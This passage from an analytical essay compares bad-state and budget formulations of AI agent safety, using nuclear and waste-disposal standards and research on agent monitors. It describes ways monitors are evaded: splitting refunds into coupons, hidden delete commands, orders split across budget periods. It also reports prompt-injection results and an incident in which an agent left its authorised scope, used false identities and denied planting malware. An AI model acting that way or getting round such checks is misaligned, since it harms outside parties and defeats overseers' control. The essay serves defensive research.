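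Spent fuel stands in pools outside the reactor, where it can overheat if the water drains away. A fire there could release a lot of radioactive material without damaging the core, so the core damage frequency does not include it.

AI capability thresholds have both weaknesses, and the size of the error is harder to estimate. The probability of severe harm from a model at the Critical level depends on who gets access, how well the safeguards work and how quickly others repair their software, and there is no equivalent of reactor physics for calculating it from these factors. Severe harm can also occur without any model reaching the threshold, for example if many copies of a less capable agent each cause small losses. If the threshold is low enough, uncertainty about the harm from models above it only makes the rule too strict. A low threshold still doesn't address harm from models below it.

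### Radioactive releases summed over 10,000 years

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose a cumulative definition for the disposal of highly radioactive waste. Its standard, 40 CFR Part 191, requires that "cumulative releases of radionuclides to the accessible environment for 10,000 years after disposal" have "less than one chance in 10" of exceeding the amounts in a table, and "less than one chance in 1,000" of exceeding ten times those amounts.

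For every 1,000 metric tons of spent fuel, the table allows 100 curies of plutonium-239, 10 curies of thorium-230, 1,000 curies of strontium-90 and 10,000 curies of technetium-99, among others. When several substances escape, the standard divides each release by its limit and adds the fractions. If Qᵢ is the total release of substance i and Lᵢ its limit, the accumulated cost is

K = Q₁/L₁ + Q₂/L₂ + …,

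and the two requirements are P(K > 1) < 0.1 and P(K > 10) < 0.001. These are two tail probabilities of the same total, with budgets of 1 and 10. A repository that released 40 curies of plutonium-239, 2 of thorium-230 and 3,000 of technetium-99 would have K = 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9. Another 20 curies of plutonium would bring it to 1.1, although no substance would have reached its own limit. The releases could come from ten separate leaks, thousands of years apart, and a single-incident rule would miss the total.

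The standard applies to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in a salt bed in New Mexico. A companion rule, 40 CFR Part 194, sets out how to calculate compliance. The operator may leave out events with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring over the 10,000 years. It must sample sets of values for uncertain quantities, such as the permeability of the rock, and for each set plot a curve showing the probability of exceeding each possible total release. It must plot enough curves that the highest has at least a 0.95 probability of lying above the 99th percentile of all possible curves. That takes 299 random samples, because 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ is just above 0.95, and the US Department of Energy has used 300. The average curve must meet the two limits with 95% statistical confidence.

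Simulation is practical here because the smallest probability in the rule is 1 in 1,000. The Department of Energy simulates 10,000 possible futures for each curve, so a repository exactly at that probability would exceed the corresponding release limit in about ten of them.

The calculation also avoids having to consider the worst policy, which was a problem for agents. Rock and groundwater make no choices, but the most likely way for waste to reach the surface is for somebody to drill into it by accident while looking for oil or gas. The EPA requires the operator to base the assumed rate of future drilling on the region's record over the past 100 years, so the calculation treats drilling as a random process with a fixed rate. A safety case for an AI agent could make a similar assumption about the agent's behaviour, but a new version of the agent might invalidate it a month later.

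The curie limits are a proxy for deaths. The EPA derived them from an estimate that a repository for 100,000 metric tons of fuel would cause no more than 1,000 premature cancer deaths over 10,000 years if it met the limits. How many deaths a release causes depends on where people live and what they eat thousands of years from now. In 1995, a National Research Council committee recommended limiting the risk to individuals instead for the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the EPA's later standard for that site limits the dose to a person living nearby. Summing releases was therefore one option among several, even for waste that leaks slowly.

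### A harm threshold without a probability

The nuclear texts give a number for the acceptable probability, and the waste standard also has detailed rules for calculating the probability. The AI texts have neither. Suppose one developer estimates a 1 in 100 chance that its model will contribute to a billion-dollar incident in the next year, and another estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance for its own model. SB 53 doesn't specify whether either risk is "material". It also doesn't prohibit either company from releasing its model because of its estimated risk, since the law's main requirements are to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents.

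The companies mostly describe likelihood in words. OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for several risk categories and adds safety margins, but it doesn't say what probability would be acceptable. Anthropic (2026) says its Risk Reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models. In the section headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". Like a low expected cost, a low expected harm doesn't rule out a small but unacceptable probability of a very large loss.

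Anthropic writes that it cannot say in detail in advance which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed or which safeguards will be enough, because AI is developing so quickly. It asks developers for strong arguments instead. This is fair, since an AI model may be replaced within months and so lacks the kind of failure record that engineers have from thousands of similar generators.

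Nuclear power also began without numerical safety goals. The first large American civilian plant began operating in 1957, and the goals came in 1986. The first full estimate of accident probabilities, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, was heavily criticized. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small loss of coolant that the operators made worse. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk.

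## Bad states and budgets in monitors for AI agents

A monitor is a program that watches an agent while it works and can warn it, block an action or end the run. AI laws and company policies mostly describe acceptable risk in words, but several research groups have built monitors that express it in numbers. Some estimate the probability that the agent will reach a bad state. Others assign a cost to each action and compare the total with a budget.

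### A Markov chain learned from an agent's runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2026) describes a monitor for bad states. An expert defines which states are unsafe, and the monitor then estimates the probability that the agent will stay out of them.

If a state included everything a household agent can see and remember, there would be far too many states to list. The expert therefore chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". A state is one combination of answers, so two facts give four states. The expert also rules out impossible transitions, such as a car reaching its destination after it has collided.

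ProbGuard estimates transition probabilities by recording runs of the agent, translating each run into a sequence of states and counting how often one state follows another. In an example with a stove, the learned probability that the stove goes on while the agent is in the kitchen is 31/184, or about 17%. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition that the expert permits, so that it doesn't treat a transition as impossible just because it is missing from the recordings. After 100 visits to a state with four permitted transitions, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/104, or about 1%. This is cautious, but if the true probability is one in a million, the estimate is almost 10,000 times too high.

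The result is a Markov chain for one agent with one policy. While the agent works, the model checker PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from the current state, and the monitor intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ. In the stove example, the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The probability of staying safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the monitor adds the safety rule, the current state and the risky transition to the agent's prompt as a warning. The agent still chooses its next action. A stricter mode halts the agent instead.

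θ determines which states trigger an intervention. The maintenance agent that never asks for approval stays safe with probability 99.0% from Working and 97.1% from Elevated. If θ is 0.9, the monitor never intervenes, even though 2% of visits to Elevated lead straight to a wiped database. If θ is 0.98, it intervenes on every visit to Elevated, including the 98% that would have caused no immediate harm.

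Wang and Wei prove that the estimate is close to the true probability, with high confidence, if the recordings contain enough visits to each state. The required number of visits grows with the square of a factor that measures how strongly small errors in the transitions affect the final probability. In the driving experiments, this factor was between 10⁷ and 10⁸, so its square was at least 10¹⁴. For driving, they therefore use a weaker guarantee that needs far fewer visits. They still recorded only 30 runs per scenario, well below what a formal guarantee requires, to test whether the warnings are useful when data are scarce.

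The proof also assumes that the true process is a Markov chain on the chosen states. If an agent's next action depends on an e-mail it read ten steps ago, the assumption fails unless one of the facts records that e-mail.

### Ten minutes away from the stove

Wang and Wei motivate their monitor with the rule that an agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen are not enough to express this rule, because both facts are the same after one minute of absence as after nine.

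For time limits, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. The countdown is idle while the agent is in the kitchen or the stove is off. When the agent leaves with the stove on, the countdown starts at K and falls by one at every step. If it runs out, the process enters a "violated" state, which is the bad state. A ten-minute limit counted in seconds gives K = 600 and 603 possible values (the numbers from 600 to 0, "idle" and "violated"). With the four original states, that makes at most 2,412 combined states.

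This is state augmentation, with a cost of 1 for each second of absence and a budget of 600, except that the total resets to zero when the agent returns. A limit on the total absence per day would need a countdown that keeps its value between absences.

Suppose the absent agent returns with probability 1% in each second. At the start of the absence, the probability that this absence breaks the rule is 0.99⁶⁰¹, or about 0.24%. After eight minutes, it is 0.99¹²¹, or about 30%. A chain without the countdown would give the same probability at both times. If θ is 0.9 and we count only the current absence, the monitor intervenes after 6 minutes and 12 seconds.

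In their driving experiments, Wang and Wei use the same construction for traffic laws. One law requires a car to start moving within ten seconds of a green light if the road is clear. The system takes ten steps per second, so K is 100. They tested the monitor in seven simulated scenarios with Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. A warning preceded every violation. At the loosest threshold, which caused no false alarms, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across scenarios. At the strictest, the longest was 38.66 seconds. A 0.01-second warning is shorter than one step of the system, so it comes too late to help.

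In household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a monitor that only added warnings to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent kept 80.4% of the task completion it achieved without a monitor. The strictest halting mode reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

A warning also changes the agent's behaviour, so the chain's estimates may no longer fit after the first one. The chain is based on recordings of an agent that received no warnings, and ProbGuard doesn't update it during use.

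### Four systems with budgets

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses an idea from insurance. Before an agent takes an action with side effects, such as issuing a refund, a program sets aside a reserve for the possible loss. The action goes ahead only if the reserve fits within the remaining budget. In *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026), many agents draw on one shared budget.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents TAS, a system that samples possible outcomes of the next step and compares the highest-cost ones with the remaining budget. In *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026), the budget is the probability of harm that the owner accepts per run, and recorded runs determine when the monitor stops the agent.

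| System | Who sets the price | What the limit applies to | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | A program with fixed rules and a safety margin | The probability that losses in a run exceed the reserves | Each reserve is large enough with high probability |
| Mohammadi | A trusted pricing service outside the agents | The sum of the charges | The charges reflect the actual losses |
| Pan and colleagues | Fixed rules and a language model | The average cost of the worst outcomes of the next step | The samples and prices are accurate |
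| Yu and colleagues | A fixed list of harmful events | The expected loss per run | Future runs resemble the recorded ones |

### Who sets the price

An agent that assigned costs to its own actions could give any action a low cost, so all four systems have other software assign the costs. The agent can still influence the cost through how it carries out a task.

Chen sorts actions into seven classes, from reading data to making commitments to outsiders. Actions in the riskier classes have a safe alternative. For example, the program can record a proposed deletion without carrying it out, or draft a large refund for a human to approve. The reserve covers the extra loss from taking the real action instead of the alternative. The agent can only propose actions, because it has no password for the database or the payment system.

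In a test of the first version, a refund of 500 dollars needed a reserve of 675 units, more than the budget of 500. But ten coupons of 50 dollars each counted as small payments and needed no reserve, so the agent could pay out the same 500 dollars. The corrected version adds up the payments to the same customer and sets the reserve at 1.5 times the amount above 50 dollars, which again gives 675 units for ten coupons. If the coupons were checked one by one, seven would still get through, since their reserve is only 450 units. Chen therefore requires the program to calculate the reserve for the whole series before it allows the first coupon.

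In another test, a general-purpose database call contained a hidden command to delete a table. The program misclassified the call as an ordinary external action and reserved 230 units instead of 1,000, so the deletion went ahead. To correct this, the program must read the command inside the call before deciding how many units to reserve.

TAS first assigns each tool call a cost using fixed rules based on the tool's name, its inputs and whether it contacts someone outside the company. A read-only search uses 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 units. A call to a tool named "send_email" that writes to an outside address uses at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8, or about 39 units. The default budget is 20 units, so by these rules alone an agent can make 50 searches but can't send a single e-mail to an outsider. TAS then combines the result with a risk score from a language model. The units reflect a judgement about risk and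 can't be directly converted to dollars or deaths.

Mohammadi also tested wrong prices. When cooperating agents misreported final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of simulated runs. Charging half the correct price for everything led to losses above the limit in 32% of runs. Charging four times the correct price kept losses down but let through only 5% of the proposed purchases by value.

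### From one step to a whole run

A run's budget must still hold after many steps. TAS draws 200 possible outcomes of a proposed action, assigns each a cost and averages the 11 highest costs. The average gives slightly more weight to higher costs, but the largest weight is only about 5% above the smallest. If the average exceeds the remaining budget, TAS rejects the action and has the agent propose another. After a few failed attempts, it ends the run with a fixed safe reply.

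A step that passes this check can still go over budget, since about 5% of its possible outcomes may cost more than what is left. If every step of a 20-step run carried this risk, the run would exceed its budget with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Pan and colleagues state their goal for the cost of the whole run, but the check covers only the next step. The check can also miss rare outcomes, since an outcome with probability one in 1,000 is missing from a sample of 200 about 82% of the time.

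The experiments measured how often attacks succeed. In one benchmark, attackers put malicious instructions either in the user's request or in material that the agent reads. Averaged over four language models, TAS reduced the success rate from 76.89% to 45.15% for instructions in the request and from 48.60% to 29.73% for instructions in the material, without reducing performance on tasks with no attack. (The average improvements given in the text are 47.95% and 70.25%, but the averages in the table correspond to about 41% and 39%.) An agent with TAS uses 2.34 times as much computation as one without a defence.

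Pan and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. With Llama 3 70B, attacks through the user's request succeeded 43.5% of the time against the full system. The rate rose to 69.75% when the system used the ordinary average instead of the average of the worst outcomes. Without the shared budget it was 87.75%, the same as with no defence.

Chen gives a guarantee for the whole run. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the reserve for action s is too small with probability at most αₛ. The probability that any reserve in the run is too small is then at most the sum of all the αₛ. If no reserve is too small, the total loss is at most the total of the reserves, which the program keeps within the budget B. Therefore

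P(K > B) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T,

where K is the total loss and T is the number of actions. This is an upper bound on the tail probability, and it holds for every policy, because the condition applies to any action the program allows, whichever policy proposes it.

The condition is hard to verify. Limiting the tail probability to 5% over 100 actions requires that each reserve be too small with probability at most 0.05%. Confirming this for one kind of action, with 95% confidence, takes about 6,000 independent trials without a failure. The 0.05% limit must also hold after every possible history, including those in which an attacker has misled the agent, which an average over trials doesn't establish. Chen leaves an empirical test of the condition to later work.

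G-CARB gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and stops the agent before the first action with a score above a threshold. To choose the threshold, it replays n recorded runs and counts how many would have contained a harmful event before the stop. It then takes the highest threshold for which

(1 + number of harmful runs) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 accounts for the possibility that the next run is harmful. With 492 recorded runs and α = 10%, up to 48 of them may be harmful. The smallest α that the formula allows is 1/493, or about 0.2%. An α of one in a million would require at least 999,999 recorded runs.

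G-CARB guarantees that the expected loss in a future run is at most α, where the average also covers the random choice of recorded runs. In the main version, the loss is 1 if any event on the list has occurred and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is the probability that a run contains such an event. Despite its name, the risk budget therefore limits the probability of reaching a bad state, and one large theft counts the same as one small theft or ten of them. If the loss were instead a sum of money, expressed as a share of some maximum, the guarantee would apply only to the average loss and would do little to limit rare large losses.

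The guarantee requires the new run and the recorded runs to be exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. This assumption can fail if attackers change their methods or the company updates the agent. The proof that replaying recordings gives the same result as live use also assumes that the monitor stays silent until it stops the agent. Warnings like ProbGuard's would require new recordings.

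Yu and colleagues tested the method on 984 recorded runs from each of two language models, with attacks hidden in what the agent reads. They split the runs in half 200 times, each time using one half to set the threshold and the other to check it. On average, the share of harmful runs stayed below α. G-CARB also computes the score from only the parts of the history that connect private data to an outgoing message. This roughly halved the number of records used and let agents finish more tasks, but a random selection of the same size did about as well.

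Another method limits the share of steps that are harmful. It met its limit, but in three of the four settings shown, the share of harmful runs was the same as with no monitor. If every run has 20 steps and one of them is harmful, the rate of harmful steps is only 5%, even though every run contains one.

### Losses with a common cause

Mohammadi simulates 50 purchasing agents for one company. Each may place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, and the company accepts a total exposure of 250,000 dollars, net of what it can recover by cancelling orders. An alert about rising prices then gives all the agents a reason to buy at once.

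With only a limit per order and a limit on how often each agent could buy, every order passed the checks, but total exposure exceeded the company's limit in all 300 simulated runs, averaging 2.4 times that limit. Ten agents stayed within the company's limit, but a thousand reached 48 times that amount, because total purchases grow with the number of agents even when each agent follows its own rules.

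A shared budget prevented this. The program charged each order 52% of its value, which is the 95th percentile of the loss after recovery, and refused any order that would have taken the total charges above 250,000 dollars. No run exceeded the limit. The average loss was 0.48 times the limit, because an order loses 25% of its value on average and 0.25/0.52 is about 0.48. However, the budget let through only 14% of the purchases proposed during the rush.

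The result depends on orders losing money independently of each other. In another experiment, the alert also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%, as might happen if a crisis made every supplier refuse cancellations. Orders then lost 75% of their value on average, while the program still charged 52%. A full budget could therefore mean a loss of 1.44 times the limit (0.75/0.52), and losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. Raising the charges helped only if the program noticed the change almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps in a 50-step rush, 39% of runs still went over the limit.

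Records of real agents suggest that shared causes matter. In one set of tests, many agents working on different tasks read the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same external action.

Charging a percentile also has a weakness when losses are rare. Suppose an action loses 100,000 dollars with probability 4% and nothing otherwise. The 95th percentile of its loss is zero, so an agent could take 100 such actions without using any of its budget. If the actions are independent, the probability of at least one loss is about 98%. Mohammadi notes that the average of the worst outcomes has better mathematical properties. If the monitor charged the average of the worst 5%, each action would use 80,000 dollars of the budget.

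### Enforcing a limit and predicting the tail

Mohammadi separates two guarantees. Total charges stay within the budget B if the accounting works, but actual losses stay within it only if the charges are right. The accounting is easy. Before each action, the program adds the charge to the running total and refuses the action if the result is above B. In a test on a single computer, recording one charge in the budgets of an agent, its workflow and the company took 2.6 microseconds. A budget with 37 binary digits is also easy to handle, because the program only adds and compares numbers.

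This is consistent with the hardness results, which concern the probability that an agent exceeds a budget when nothing stops it. Enforcement changes the model by removing every action that would take the total above B. Every policy then has zero probability of exceeding B, so the probability doesn't need to be computed.

A monitor has to check an action before the agent takes it. Mohammadi also simulated an emergency stop that halts all agents once the observed losses reach the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the information was immediate, but at 2.2 times the limit when it was delayed by 50 time steps, because the agents had already placed the orders.

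Checking the budget once the payment amount is known also helps. Suppose the refund agent always verifies claims and the payment system blocks any payment that would take the shift above 100 dollars. Payments never exceed the budget, but in 78.4% of shifts the system blocks a refund for a valid claim. If the system instead had to reserve 60 dollars before each verification, without knowing whether the claim is valid, it would refuse a verification in 91% of shifts.

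Without the block, 78.4% is also the probability that this agent exceeds its budget. For a fixed policy, the tail probability always equals the probability that the limit interrupts the agent's work, if the limit takes effect exactly when the total would first exceed B. Predicting how often a limit will interrupt an agent therefore requires the tail probability. An estimate from simulation is usually good enough, since an error leads to delays instead of overspending.

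Enforcing a budget also doesn't control how an agent uses it. In Chen's experiments with a live database, three language models each had tasks that gave them a reason to delete data they should have kept. With a budget of 500 units, the program prevented the loss in all 30 runs. Deleting a whole table required a reserve of about 6,400 units, so a budget of 6,500 allowed it. With that budget, two of the models deleted the table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five. An owner who wants to rule out a deletion has to set the reserve it requires above the budget, which has the same effect as forbidding the action.

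Predicting harm in advance is still necessary if the harm depends on chance after the agent has acted, or if someone has to approve an agent before it starts work. ProbGuard makes the calculation manageable by reducing the agent to a small Markov chain, and TAS does so by limiting the calculation to the next step. Neither computes the tail probability for a whole run of the actual agent.

### The state of the evidence

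In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in LLM agents. They consider monitoring during a run the most mature way to enforce safety, and cite a 65.37% reduction in unsafe actions, the same figure as in ProbGuard's household tests. But they find that the guarantees cover only single steps or short periods. Their systematic search ended in May 2026, before most of the four budget systems appeared.

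Writing the safety rules is also a bottleneck. On one benchmark, when language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A mistranslation makes the monitor enforce the wrong rule, whether that rule defines a bad state or a budget.

Dantas and colleagues also report a "verifier tax" in a study of agents that handle transactions for customers. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents found other unsafe ways to reach their goals, much as coupons could replace a refund in Chen's first version.

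The review gives seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating on GRADE, a scale for the certainty of evidence. Each rests on only one or two studies in narrow areas, so further research is likely to produce substantially different figures. The verifier tax comes from a single study.

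## Which formulation an agent's safety specification needs

A designer who writes a safety specification for an agent has to decide which harms to describe as bad states and which to limit with a budget. Storing the running total in the state turns a budget into a bad state, so one could argue that bad states are enough for every harm. The argument has four premises:

1. Finite memory can track the harm. The designer can then store the tracked quantity in the state and mark the states in which the harm has occurred.
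2. The designer knows in advance how much harm counts as a catastrophe.
3. The enlarged model is still small enough to solve.
4. Software can observe each increment of harm and put a price on it.

If all four hold, a specification is a list of bad states with a probability limit for each.

### Harms that need unlimited memory

Suppose a company allows its maintenance agent to delete files as long as it has never deleted more than it has backed up. The agent can make any number of backups first, so the surplus of backups over deletions can be any whole number, and a finite set of states can't record every possible surplus.

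The designer can solve this by capping the stored surplus at, say, 10,000. The stored surplus never exceeds the true surplus, so the model marks every catastrophe, but it sometimes marks one when none has occurred. For example, an agent with 15,000 spare backups enters the bad state after 10,001 deletions instead of 15,001.

Other harms occur because the agent fails to do something. If it switches off an alarm and never switches it back on, there is no particular moment when the run goes wrong, so there is no state to mark as bad. As in the rule about the stove, the specification can set a deadline, so that the run enters a bad state once the alarm has been off for an hour.

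Adding memory to the state doesn't turn a limit on an average into a bad state to avoid. A shift that pays out 120 dollars can come from a policy that meets an expected-cost limit of 100 dollars or from one that breaks it, so the shift itself doesn't violate the limit. Requiring equal refund rates for two groups of customers is the same kind of requirement. Few people would call one such shift a catastrophe, so bad states are still enough to specify catastrophes, but a specification that also limits averages needs more.

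### One billion dollars and one hundred billion

Suppose two agents each lose more than a billion dollars in one run out of 10,000. In those runs, one agent loses 1.1 billion and the other 100 billion. If the specification's only bad state is "lost more than a billion", both agents reach it with the same probability. The specification puts no limit on what an agent does after it passes the threshold, because further losses don't change that probability.

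The remedy is to use several thresholds, as the American standard for radioactive waste does. For example, the designer could allow a loss above 1 billion dollars with probability at most 10⁻⁴, above 10 billion with probability at most 10⁻⁵, and above 100 billion with probability at most 10⁻⁶. Suppose no run can lose more than a trillion dollars. With only the lowest threshold, the average loss beyond the first billion could be as high as 999 billion × 10⁻⁴, or about 100 million dollars per run. With all three, it is at most

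9 × 10⁻⁴ + 90 × 10⁻⁵ + 900 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0027 billion dollars,

or 2.7 million. The three terms cover the losses between 1 and 10 billion, between 10 and 100 billion, and above 100 billion.

The extra thresholds add little computation. After rounding, the number of levels doesn't depend on the size of the threshold, so three thresholds need three models of the same size. Losses above the highest threshold still all count the same, so that threshold should be close to the largest loss the agent could cause.

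### Harm without a known threshold

For some harms, nobody knows the threshold. This problem comes up in the debate about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause such a catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that it would be an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. According to the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions would weaken society until a triggering event caused an unrecoverable collapse.

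Under the decisive hypothesis, a single system reaches every part of society and quickly makes itself harder to stop. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each disrupt a few sectors, and the disruptions gradually reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 begins with years of deepfakes, surveillance, insecure devices and job losses. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents, financial markets collapse, and governments that have lost the public's trust can't restore order.

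The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks corresponds poorly to the one between bad states and budgets. Exceeding a budget is itself the catastrophe, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario the catastrophe is the collapse, and the accumulated damage c only affects the probability h(c) that the next shock causes it. A budget is the special case in which h jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit. State augmentation can handle any h by storing c and letting each shock lead to collapse with probability h(c). However, nobody has measured h. Kasirzadeh suggests that risk assessments, historical trends, expert opinion and continuous monitoring could help to set critical thresholds, but leaves the values to later work.

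In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses financial crises as the model case. As long as banks hold enough cash overall, a bank that runs short can borrow from the others, so its trouble doesn't spread and regulators get no warning that reserves are falling across the system. Vredenburgh therefore recommends stress tests, which simulate shocks to find out how much resilience is left. This amounts to estimating h at the current level of damage without waiting for a real shock.

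Her second concern is scope. The precautionary principle says, roughly, that we should not choose policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. Deploying one more AI system adds so little risk that the principle permits it, but the principle might forbid the whole series of deployments. The threshold is also likely to be vague, so no single deployment seems to cross it. A designer can deal with the vagueness by setting a limit well below any plausible threshold, but the problem of scope remains, because limiting each company's risk doesn't limit the total unless somebody also adds up the risk across companies.

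Kasirzadeh answers two objections to the accumulative hypothesis. The first is that past civilizations have collapsed without causing extinction or permanent decline. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards, and most economies were growing again in 2021. The second objection is that nobody can track so many interacting disruptions. She replies that this complexity is realistic and is a reason for better monitoring and simulation. That justifies research, but a designer can't put the hypothesis into a specification until the research produces results.

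Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in a reply to Vredenburgh, note that a single scenario can combine both kinds of risk: AI systems might accumulate power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once. They also argue that their model of AI risk covers both kinds because it uses a long time horizon. A reachability probability also covers both, because it includes every path to the bad state, however slow. But a useful limit on that probability still has to specify a period, as it does for an agent that works indefinitely.

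### Fifty agents in one model

When many agents cause harm together, the model can become too large even if the budget is small. If each of 50 agents has a model with five states, the joint model has 5⁵⁰ states, about 9 × 10³⁴. Rounding the costs doesn't help, because the model's size comes from the combinations of the agents' states, not from the budget.

If the agents are interchangeable, we only need to know how many are in each state. There are 316,251 ways to distribute 50 agents over five states. Adding a shared total with 2,000 levels gives about 630 million combined states, which is large but feasible.

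If the agents differ, the designer can give each one a share of the budget and check it in its own model. The fleet can exceed the total only if some agent exceeds its share, so the probability that the fleet does so is at most the sum of the agents' probabilities of exceeding their shares. However, an agent can't use what another leaves over. A compromise is to allow larger shares that add up to more than the total, if software also enforces the total. In a simulation by Mohammadi, a misbehaving group of agents used so much of a shared budget that another group completed only 48% of its work. With a sub-budget of 60% of the total, that group completed 89%, and the limit for the whole company still held.

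### Seeing each step and pricing it

The hardest premise to satisfy is that the harm can be observed and assigned a cost. If the harm happens outside the company's systems, a designer can only mark an earlier state as a stand-in for it.

Even inside the company's systems, someone has to recognise that a series of ordinary steps is becoming dangerous. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 language models do this as monitors. It used 1,139 simulated runs, each marked at the first sign of risk and at the step where continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one run, the system reports that some files are tagged "critical", and the agent later skips the confirmation and deletes them in bulk.

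The best model, GPT-4o, stopped the run between the two points and correctly named the type of risk in only 40.74% of cases. On average, the models intervened too early in 46.61% of cases and too late in 0.44%. Many of the smaller models seemed to react to alarming words, since their performance largely collapsed when Sun and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it drafted the labels, which a second model and human reviewers then checked.

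For harms with a natural unit, a simple counter avoids these errors of judgement. Mohammadi simulated attackers who split a $1.5 million transfer into many orders, each below the per-order limit. Checking each order separately let the full amount through, while a shared budget let through only $459,000, however finely the attackers split the transfer.

When Mohammadi's proposed system can't classify an action, it assigns the highest cost of any type the action might belong to, so a mistake delays work instead of causing a loss. Money, outages and leaked data may have no common unit, so he suggests a separate budget for each, which the designer can check in a separate model.

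### Four cases

| Harm | Formulation | Memory | Does exact precision matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a production database | Bad state | Whether a working backup exists | No, but the software must recognise the database |
| Refunds above a daily limit | Budget that restarts every day | The day's total | For blocking payments, yes; for predicting overspending, no |
| Personal records leaked one at a time | Budget, or a bad state if one leak is already too many | The number of leaks, or a list of the people affected | Usually not; the price per record matters more |
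| Access outside the authorised scope | Bad state | The current list of permitted systems | Not in the arithmetic, but the boundary must be exact |

A single command can destroy a production database, so the specification can treat the loss as a bad state rather than an accumulated cost. But an agent can also delete the data row by row, which a specification that forbids only the command for deleting a table would not prevent. The designer should therefore define the bad state by its result, such as "the company has permanently lost at least 1% of its records". The model then needs a rough count of lost rows and the age of the oldest backup. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, an agent that corrupts a few rows a day for longer than that leaves no clean copy.

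Software that enforces a refund limit needs the exact total to block payments, but a total rounded to a few dollars is good enough for predicting how often the limit will interrupt work. Because the limit restarts daily, an agent can use all of it just before midnight and again just after. In Mohammadi's simulation, attackers who spread their orders over three budget periods got 72% of the planned amount through. Adding a monthly limit would reduce this, but the software would have to store another total.

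Leaked records can't be taken back, so the total never goes down. To count each person only once, the software needs a list of who has already been affected. For 1,000 customers the list takes only 1,000 bits, but it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, far too many for an explicit model. Counting every leak, including repeats, needs only 1,001 levels for a limit of up to 1,000 leaks, and the count is never lower than the number of people affected. Adding up records can still understate the harm if they reveal more together, for example when one contains a patient's postcode and birth date and another links these to a diagnosis. If the company accepts no leaks at all, the budget is zero, and exceeding it is the same as entering a bad state.

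An agent leaves its authorised scope as soon as it connects to a system that is not on its list, so the specification can treat this as a bad state without adding up costs. If people can approve new systems during the run, the state has to record those approvals. A single bad state doesn't measure how far the agent goes after leaving its scope.

### Nineteen actions in 122 test runs

A recent test illustrates the last case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked AI agents to break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

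The share of runs, 10 out of 122 or 8.2%, estimates the probability of reaching the bad state "acted outside the scope" under the test's conditions. It differs strongly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

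If each action costs 1, the 19 actions give an expected cost of 19/122, or about 0.16 per run. We can't tell from either figure how the actions were distributed among the runs. Mythos 5's 17 actions could have been two in each of eight runs and one in the ninth, or one in each of eight runs and nine in the last. The second pattern is much more worrying, because one agent would have kept going after leaving its scope. AISI writes that most cases came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so the distribution was probably closer to the second pattern.

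In the worst run, the agent also did more than its number of actions suggests. According to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, over a timeline of 34.5 hours. It created a second identity to endorse the code, e-mailed the maintainers under false names, and denied it when another user warned that the code was malware. Measured as a share of runs, all of this counts as one run out of 122.

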